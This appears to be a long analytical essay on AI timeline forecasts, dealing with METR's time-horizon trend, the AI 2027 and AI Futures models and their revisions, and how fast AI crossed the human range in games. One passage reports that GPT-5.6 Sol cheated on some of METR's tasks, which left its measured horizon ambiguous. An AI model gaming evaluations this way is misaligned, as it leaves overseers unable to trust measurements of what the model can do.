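One complaint was that the accelerating curve makes the time horizon infinite on a date that doesn't depend on how short the horizon is at the start. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 reaches infinity in December 2028. An AI that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks at the start would reach it on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

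The group replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. In their view, the horizon doubles more easily when the AI is already more capable, so doublings would take much longer for an AI with a tiny horizon. This answers the objection about a starting horizon of nanoseconds, but it means that the date depends heavily on the first doubling time and on the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. In April 2025 the forecasters had treated that 10% as certain.

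They had two main reasons to expect acceleration. One, which METR's researchers had also given, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doublings never reach infinity. This argument is sound if such an AI will exist, but growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before it arrives. Lifland grants this possibility, though he doubts it.

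The other reason later doublings should be easier is that long projects depend more on skills that carry over from one to another. Getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas getting from a thousand years to two thousand would mostly take planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Lifland tested the idea on his own experience of coding, before working out what his answers meant for the curve. They implied that moving from one-week to four-week tasks takes about two thirds as much progress as moving from one hour to four. Moving from one year to four would take only about an eighth as much as moving from one week to four. By his estimates, the 10% rule is slightly too aggressive for short tasks and much too cautious for long ones. Lifland doesn't call this strong evidence, and it is one programmer's impression of projects that are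 mostly well beyond anything METR has tested.

Past data don't settle whether the doubling time is shrinking or constant. In METR's figures, the 80% horizon rose from about one minute for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nearly four doublings in 23 months. Running the 10% rule backwards from 4.5 months also gives 23 months for those doublings, but a constant doubling time of six months fits just as well. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's longer series. They matched it almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that one can draw many lines through the data, and said it relied more on the conceptual arguments.

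It withdrew one of those arguments. In a footnote, *Timelines Forecast* had noted that companies used to hold back finished models for longer (reportedly seven months for GPT-4, compared with about one for Grok 3) and had taken this as a further sign of acceleration. But if delays are getting shorter, they more likely make progress by release date look faster than it was, because models come out closer together than companies finish them.

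The most consequential error was in the code. The model raises the progress multiplier gradually from today's value to the value for a superhuman coder, which Lifland put at 1.1 and 8.5. The forecasters meant to interpolate the part above 1, since a multiplier of 1 means no help from AI. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

but the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The simulated AI was therefore helping far too much, far too early. If one ran the faulty formula backwards, it also gave multipliers below 1 for earlier years, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Correcting it moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

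Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change was to model diminishing returns better, so that further progress on software required ever more research. This added 13 months to the trend method's median and eight months to the gaps method's. Lifland also made acceleration more likely at longer horizons, instead of fixing its probability at the start.

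| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | Extending the trend | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 revision | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| With the later correction to the code | November 2029 | – |

Altogether, the median from the trend method moved by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, without any new evidence about AI. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group reasonably says that such revisions are normal in a young field and that 30% is still a lot. But the model involved so many judgements that a reader had little hope of spotting the problem from the results, because the earlier date looked as reasonable as the later one.

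titotal's broader view is that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good fit to past data. Lifland answers that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on when AI will be able to do legal work, whether or not they put a number on it. He considers a flawed model with adjustments better than intuition alone. The group replaced the model in December 2025 with one that uses the time horizon differently.

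### Other domains

In July 2025 METR checked whether the trend also appeared outside its own tests. It took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long their tasks take people, and calculated time horizons from published scores. For many of the benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it assumed the same β of 0.6 as for its own tasks. METR warns that any single result is noisy.

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
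|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, METR's own tasks | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by time between failures | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This partly supports the forecasters' choice of coding, because doubling times there are typical of work done by reading, writing and calculating. But the length of the tasks AI can complete differs greatly between domains. Epoch AI also uses the example of operating a computer. On simple tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds, people succeeded about 73% of the time and the best AI a little over 40%. By contrast, AI could quickly find information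 in texts that would take most people days to read.

The illustration above shows how adding another domain would change the date. If a superhuman coder must also operate a computer through its screen, and AI is still 40 to 100 times worse at this than at coding, the threshold is five to seven doublings further away. With both horizons doubling every four months, Jurkovic's date moves from June 2028 to between April and September 2030. At Tesla's doubling time of 20 months, AI would reach his threshold in December 2036, more than ten years away, and Lifland's in 2047, 21 years away.

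Progress in self-driving cars is a poor basis for forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive. On the main computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators studied, and better tools might fix that quickly. But METR points out that the date of automation probably depends on the last skills to be automated, and its sample has few domains in which AI is weak. Hardly any of the benchmarks test the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

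Length doesn't measure difficulty well for every kind of task. An older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, mostly because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. On a set of freelance programming jobs, METR found that a job's price barely predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although the work was much like METR's own tasks.

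Even within software, METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has goals that no program can score. AI did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and in later work its results dropped substantially when METR judged its whole output instead of running automatic tests. METR doesn't know whether AI is a fixed number of months behind on real work or is also improving more slowly on it. The forecasters can add a fixed lag to their estimates, as the gaps method does, but if the lag is growing, any fixed number of months will become too small.

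### The trend since April 2025

So far, the horizon has grown at least as fast as the forecasters assumed. It started at 15 minutes in the model, and about 14 months later METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. With a constant doubling time of seven months, it would have reached one hour by then, and with 4.5 months, about two hours and ten minutes. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would have reached 2.9 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, and it tests only the assumed growth rate, not the assumed endpoint.

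Newer models are also becoming hard to place on the scale at all. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its 50% horizon depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
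| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. How cheating is scored can therefore shift the starting point by more than the error in the code shifted the forecast.

METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To check whether an AI had reached even Jurkovic's threshold, METR would need tasks that take people around 250 hours, and would have to pay skilled people to spend six weeks or more on each one.

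## The revised AI Futures Model and METR's simpler alternative

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculation behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model. The new model still uses METR's time horizon, but only to estimate how much effective compute it takes to train an automated coder. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be very fast and cheap. To estimate when an automated coder will arrive, the model simulates a leading AI company whose staff, chips and AI systems all help improve its algorithms.

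The AI Futures Model bases its effective compute requirement on coding tests, whereas Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts based theirs on the brain. One co-author wrote in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that they could have taken the requirement from Cotra's biological anchors instead. The group thinks coding tests are better evidence because forecasters can watch AI improve on them.

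### From coding to superintelligence

The first stage ends with the automated coder. METR's trend relates time horizons to dates, so the forecasters simulate what human researchers would have achieved without AI and use the result to convert these dates into effective compute. They then extend the trend until it reaches the horizon they think an automated coder needs. In December, Kokotajlo set this horizon at three years and Lifland at 125 years. One of the forecasters, apparently Kokotajlo, agreed with a critic that 125 years was "complete overkill" for automating most of the coding.

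In the model, adding coders speeds up research by much less than the increase in their number. Extra coders get in each other's way, so the model assumes that ten times as many, human or AI, work only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). They also have to wait for chips to run their experiments on. The forecasters are very unsure how much this wait matters. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

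In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as a median researcher does. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all the human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself until, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. The group calls this superintelligence.

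| Stage | Data | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | METR's time horizons | The horizon an automated coder needs; whether doublings get easier; future growth in chips and staff |
| Automating research taste | A survey with 12 respondents; how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures | AI's taste when it automates coding; how badly a shortage of chips holds up experiments |
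| Acceleration | Estimates of past growth in software efficiency | Whether these relationships hold beyond human level; how research ability translates into other abilities |

The group says that only some of the model's values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### When better taste is enough

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually need what the group calls a taste-only singularity. In this situation AI research keeps accelerating just because the AI gets better at choosing experiments, with no extra chips and no further help from coding. The condition for it follows from two assumptions. Software efficiency S grows at a rate

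dS/dt = research effort × S^(1 − β)

where β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. And each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of research taste. If chips and coding stay fixed, research effort grows in proportion to S^m, so the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). It rises if m is greater than β and falls if m is smaller. Each doubling of taste then takes

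2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, which gives 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027's takeoff model, the equivalent figure was about 0.7. The new model's inputs vary widely, though. Doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027.

Small changes to m can reverse the result. In August 2026, after seeing an unpublished test of research taste by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much better top researchers are. By a rough calculation, these changes raise m to about 0.29, so each doubling takes only 7% longer than the last. Kokotajlo estimates that taste improves faster than Lifland does, which, with Lifland's β, would put m at about 0.38 and make each doubling take 11% less time than the last.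 Both forecasters' estimates of taste are guesses about a skill that researchers have only just begun to measure.

A fast takeoff is possible even without a taste-only singularity, because the simulated company keeps buying chips. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

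### Why the date moved back

With every input at its median, the April 2025 model put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings of the time horizon get easier, and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model gives December 2031, between three and five years later. The group breaks down the longer shift roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
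| The company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on researchers | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Part of the first delay came from corrections the forecasters had already made in 2025, for diminishing returns to research and for the error in the code. That error was only about half the reason the old model's estimates of AI's help before full automation were so high. The forecasters had also chosen a formula that gave higher estimates for those years than the new model does.

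Only 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from new evidence about AI, namely that METR's 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. The rest came from rethinking how AI companies do research. Several newspapers made the change look different by comparing the group's old most likely year with its new medians, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

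With Lifland's inputs, the revised model predicted an automated coder in late 2030, but he set his own median at mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's forecast, and was glad he had once the errors in that model were discovered.

### METR's eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in about 15 hours in February 2026, has eight. It drops the time horizon, treats coding and research taste as one skill, and starts from how much AI already speeds up research. There are two equations:

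dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is again software efficiency, L is human labour and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute. f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does three quarters of all tasks, each remaining task gets four times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute to progress. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there towards 100%, which it never reaches.

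| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25–50% (research labour goes 1.33 to 2 times as far) |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5–4.2 |
| α + ζ, combined returns to labour and computing power | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12–35% |
| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
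| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa calls these basically educated guesses, which he took from other timeline models and from asking around. The note therefore reasons from a speed-up of research that nobody had properly measured, and its result isn't independent of the model it was meant to simplify.

With middle values, AI does 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of about two million before AI does 99%. Computing power grows 2.6 times a year and software efficiency 5 times, so effective compute grows 13 times a year. At that rate, AI reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031. The median in Kwa's simulations is a little later (the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032) because growth in computing power slows and improvements get harder. If 1/v is 1.5, the same calculation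 gives the end of 2028, and if it is 4.2, May 2034.

AI's help with research makes little difference in the model. At 99% automation each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour, but with Kwa's values for α this makes software progress only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. In the comments on *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a reader switched off all software progress and found that AI still reached 99% automation by 2045, from growth in computing power alone. Replacing the first equation with one in which a shortage of chips slows research more added only about two years. The forecast depends mostly on the second equation, and Kwa chose its S-shape because it was the simplest available. He agreed that the shape matters a great deal and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

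Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down. One of the AI Futures authors, apparently Lifland, replied that Kwa's simple model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa accepted that he was less certain than his model implied.

### 2028 or 2049

Kwa dropped the time horizon mainly because of one parameter in the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor. It sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the previous one. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less than the last, and at 1, they all take the same amount. Kwa found that changing this factor alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, the result for a factor of 1.

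The factor also has a large effect on other people's forecasts, though not always as large. One of the model's authors set it to 0.99 and got January 2040. A reader who set it to 1 got 2042, presumably with different values for other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, a constant doubling time gives 2034, five years later than his usual setting. If that constant doubling time is four months, the forecast is 2030.

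Lifland's requirement of 125 years explains much of the difference. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at half an hour and the first doubling takes five and a half months, the forecasters' estimate in December 2025. Leaving out everything else in the model, these are the times to each requirement:

| Later doublings | To 3 years | To 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time | 42 months | 48 months |
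| All take the same time | 75 months | 104 months |

The choice between the two rows makes a difference of less than three years for Kokotajlo and almost five for Lifland. The model widens the gap because it counts doublings in effective compute, whose growth slows in the model in the 2030s, so any doublings left by then take longer.

Kokotajlo answers that one shouldn't change only the factor. Steady doublings never reach the infinite horizon of an AI that beats people at projects of every length, so anyone who insists on them must mean something else by "horizon" and may need a different requirement for the automated coder. This is a fair objection to the 2049 forecast, which combines steady doublings with a requirement chosen for a different kind of trend, but it doesn't establish the right factor.

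Kwa also tried to rule out 2049 with evidence. According to the AI Futures website, having AI was like having 1.6 times as many software engineers, which in his model means that AI did 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026. If it did at most 20% a year earlier, automation is rising fast enough that AI should do 95% of AI R&D by the time it has a horizon of 14 years, well short of 125 years. He thought this should put the date before about 2045. The author who had called his model overconfident replied that the website should have said 1.8, and that there was too little evidence about the speed-up to rely on any such extrapolation. Using 1.8 in Kwa's calculation reduces the 14 years to about one. That strengthens his argument against 2049, but it also shows that the method is too sensitive to rely on much, since nobody could measure the difference between 1.6 and 1.8.

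Another reader objected to treating a wide range of dates as a fault, because the future may really be that uncertain. Kwa replied that the AI Futures Model uses the time horizon to predict how much AI speeds up research, and that it would be better to collect data on the speed-up itself. He is probably right, but his own narrower range of dates comes from the narrow ranges he gave his inputs rather than from such data. He and the AI Futures author agreed that the speed-up could plausibly become the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

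### April 2026: new results and a lower bar

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts for the automated coder earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

| Change | New data or new judgement? |
|---|---|
| METR's expanded set of tasks | Data |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Data |
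| Present doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Judgement, based largely on the same data |
| Required horizon cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | Judgement |

Kokotajlo's lower requirement would bring his forecast forward by about six months if every doubling took four months, but he expects doublings to get shorter. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the lower requirement accounts for only about two months of a shift of about a year and a half. Lifland's forecast moved by at least as much without a lower requirement, so the faster trend was probably enough to bring both dates forward considerably. In December, Kokotajlo had suspected that the recent speed-up was temporary. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and they couldn't keep expanding it at that pace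 once it took up most of their training compute. He expected the trend to fall back towards its long-run average, but the new models stayed on the faster trend.

Kokotajlo's decision to lower the bar because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive is harder to assess. It may be right, since people who use a system every day learn things about it that METR's tests can't measure. But Opus 4.6 had already brought the forecast forward by raising the trend, and lowering the bar brought it forward again. If the higher trend and the favorable impression reflect the same abilities, Kokotajlo counted some of the evidence twice.

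The horizon requirement also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The same forecaster puts the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. On this view, AI could pass Kokotajlo's one-year mark on some kinds of software tasks long before it could replace a company's engineers.

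### August 2026: three anchors

By August, Lifland and colleagues had lost some confidence in the time horizon. They doubted that any finite horizon would be enough. They also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about whether doublings get easier, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one based on revenue.

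They now give most weight to the coding speed-up. In its simplest form, this method takes the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubles the speed of coding today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months. Starting from mid-August 2026, other inputs give these dates:

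| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the excess | Speed-up needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The choice of threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, whereas raising a time-horizon threshold from one year to 125 years requires seven more doublings.

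The starting estimate of how much AI speeds up work is uncertain, and using 4 rather than 1.04 moves the forecast date for the automated coder by more than two and a half years. The 4 in the table comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and the 1.04 is the low end of what METR found in an experiment. METR thought its own result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The survey figure is probably too high, because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

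Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was better than Anthropic's long-term trend predicted. However, the 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo argues that overestimation doesn't affect the growth rate unless it is getting worse, but that is true only if the surveys are otherwise comparable, and these two may not be. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

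A reader of the AI Futures Project's post also questioned the endpoint, arguing that a company can't fire its programmers, however much AI speeds them up, if AI achieves nothing without them. In Kwa's model, for example, a speed-up of 20 means AI does 95% of the work and people still have to do the other 5%. The AI Futures Model avoids this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The forecasters find it unrealistic that some tasks would always need people, and they may well be right, but data on the speed-up can't confirm this while people are still doing part of the work.

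The revenue anchor assumes that a company's revenue grows exponentially with its models' scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. So far the leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and assume revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess what the leading company's revenue will be when it first has an automated coder. At those growth rates, if the guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date for the automated coder moves by 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easier to observe than coding speed, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

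| Anchor | What it extends | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Results on METR's tasks | Easiest to measure of the two coding measures | Nobody knows what horizon is enough |
| Coding speed-up | How much faster engineers work with AI | The finish line is least uncertain | Surveys and experiments disagree about today's value |
| Revenue | Sales at the leading AI company | Companies and journalists report it | Many things besides ability affect it |

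All three anchors gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo, because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence that none of the three is far off, but it is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would provide. The same people chose all the inputs, and all three anchors use the same model of how fast effective compute grows, so an error in that model would shift all three dates together. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple speed-up model before he set his speed-up inputs.

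Kokotajlo added a fourth check by comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He brought his forecast forward by a month because of this comparison. But in the scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI does more of the research, and the comparison can so far cover only the slower period before that.

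Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%, and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, which he lowered to 80%. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. The group hadn't made this clear before, so some of the change in its forecasts since April may come from answering a slightly different question.

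More evidence hasn't brought the forecasters closer together either. In August, a reader pointed out that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything hadn't shrunk, even though Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, they revised their views again. They estimated that AI speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 1.7, compared with Lifland's estimate of 1.1 when the model came out. If both figures are right, the amount above 1 grew from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling about every four months, which is a little faster than Kokotajlo had assumed for coding alone.

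## Games and the span of human skill

Once AI can do all the coding, the length of a takeoff depends largely on how long AI takes to go from the level of an ordinary researcher to far beyond the best one. This hasn't happened in research, but in several games programs have gone from the level of an ordinary player to far beyond the best human, and old ratings and match results show roughly how long that took.

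AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, on which a beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500, a professional 2200 and the best human on record 2882. A program was playing at about 800 in 1957, and a program called Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so computers took 49 years to cross the human range. AI Impacts doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov as the end date, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The starting date is less certain, because it comes from an unsourced chart by Hans Moravec, and another unsourced chart has a program above 1000 in about 1950. Ending in 1997 or starting in 1950 would put the crossing time between 40 and 56 years.

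Early Go programs seldom played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could only establish that they were better than beginners by 1987. She estimates that AI finished crossing the human range in 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could beat Ke Jie more than 11% of the time, the October version would beat him more than half the time.

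| Domain | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any human, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Better than any human, 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, about 2019 | About 21 |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

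The draughts and StarCraft figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (both 2020). The fast exception, which AI Impacts (2020) also measured, covers a much narrower range of skill, since it ends at a person with some training rather than a world champion. The list is also short because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* mentions, researchers test programs on some tasks only against experts, so nobody knows when the programs passed beginners.

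In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) inferred from the games that general AI would also take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. She reasoned that if AI crosses the human range slowly in each narrow skill, and at different times in different skills, combining the skills shouldn't make the crossing much faster. She noted that she could be wrong because progress in chess may have come mostly from faster chips, while general AI might depend more on algorithms or data. Human thinking might also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs did, which gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware.

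Yudkowsky had argued the opposite from biology. He reasoned that a mouse and a chimpanzee differ far more than an average person and Einstein do, so an AI that had climbed from mouse to chimpanzee might pass through the human range very quickly. The Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* tries to reconcile this with Grace's data. Perhaps brains are so badly suited to chess that most players use very little of their capacity. Or a program may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average stays within the human range for years. Self-driving software, for example, has faster reflexes than any driver but had trouble with ice and animals on the road. This second explanation applies most directly to research, where AI already codes better than it chooses experiments. But the post describes it as surprising that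 the average should land in the human range so often, and doesn't settle on an explanation.

### Decades or hours

In October 2017 DeepMind published a version of AlphaGo that had learned without any human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, adjusting a neural network to predict good moves and the eventual winner (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Its successor AlphaZero used the same approach for several games, and VentureBeat reports that training took 9 hours for chess, about 12 hours for shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days for Go.

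Computers took 49 years to master chess if we count all the research, including the time spent waiting for faster chips, or 9 hours if we count only a single run of a method that already worked. Even the 9 hours depended on how much hardware DeepMind could afford. It generated the practice games on 5,000 specialised chips, and a single chip would have taken about five years for chess and 178 years for Go.

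A forecaster who expects AI to spend the takeoff inventing and testing new methods should start from the years of research and estimate how much faster AI would do that research. The hours of training would be the better guide if a method already existed and only needed to run longer. AI companies do have training methods that improve with more computation, but these forecasts are mostly about finding better methods.

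### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his side of his old debate with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he recalled that Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. It was also simpler than its predecessors and came from a single laboratory. Within about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind lost interest in the contest. No AI had needed to improve its own design for this to happen, though Yudkowsky had based most of his case for a sudden takeoff on that mechanism. He admitted the speed had surprised him too and he had lost money betting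 against it.

Hanson had answered a similar argument after AlphaGo's earlier wins by repeating, on his blog Overcoming Bias, his view that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, though a single one sometimes makes a big difference to one product. In 2017 he added that AlphaGo Zero was another of the many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as the standard methods for sorting a list. Programmers have had such tools for decades and still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways. He therefore considered one more tool little evidence about whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields.

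That last estimate now looks badly wrong. Language models have also shown that one fairly simple design can learn a very wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But no laboratory has pulled far ahead of all the others, and building the models has taken an enormous industry, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the same case with Yudkowsky in 2021 and asked how far AlphaGo Zero had departed from the earlier trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's figures put AlphaGo Zero some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of that gain came from using more hardware during games, and matches between related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Christiano first estimated that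 AlphaGo Zero was about five years ahead of the trend, but he settled on roughly ten after working through the numbers.

He explained the jump by how little effort had gone into Go before DeepMind. When a technology matters to the economy, many people are already working on it and have found most of the easy improvements, so large jumps become rare. Yudkowsky replied that one can usually find some measure on which the past looks smooth, and that going from strong amateur to the best in the world in about four years was a huge leap by any sensible measure. He also expected AI to differ from ordinary technologies once it no longer needed the human economy.

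Christiano's explanation fits the present well. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so AI research is far less neglected than Go programming was in 2012, which is a reason to expect fairly steady progress until AI research is automated. The explanation is less informative about what happens afterwards. Christiano agreed that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, it would happen extremely fast.

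### What a game gives for free

VentureBeat's figures imply that AlphaZero learned from at least 2.9 billion board positions. It needed only computation to generate them, and every game ended with an indisputable result. An AI learning to do research has no such supply of practice. Testing a promising idea may take weeks of computing time, and people may still disagree about whether the result matters.

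Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that Go is a closed system, but argued that people had the same rules and boards and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. This shows that AI can learn far faster than people when both have all the information they need, but not how fast it would learn when each piece of information requires an experiment, because thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

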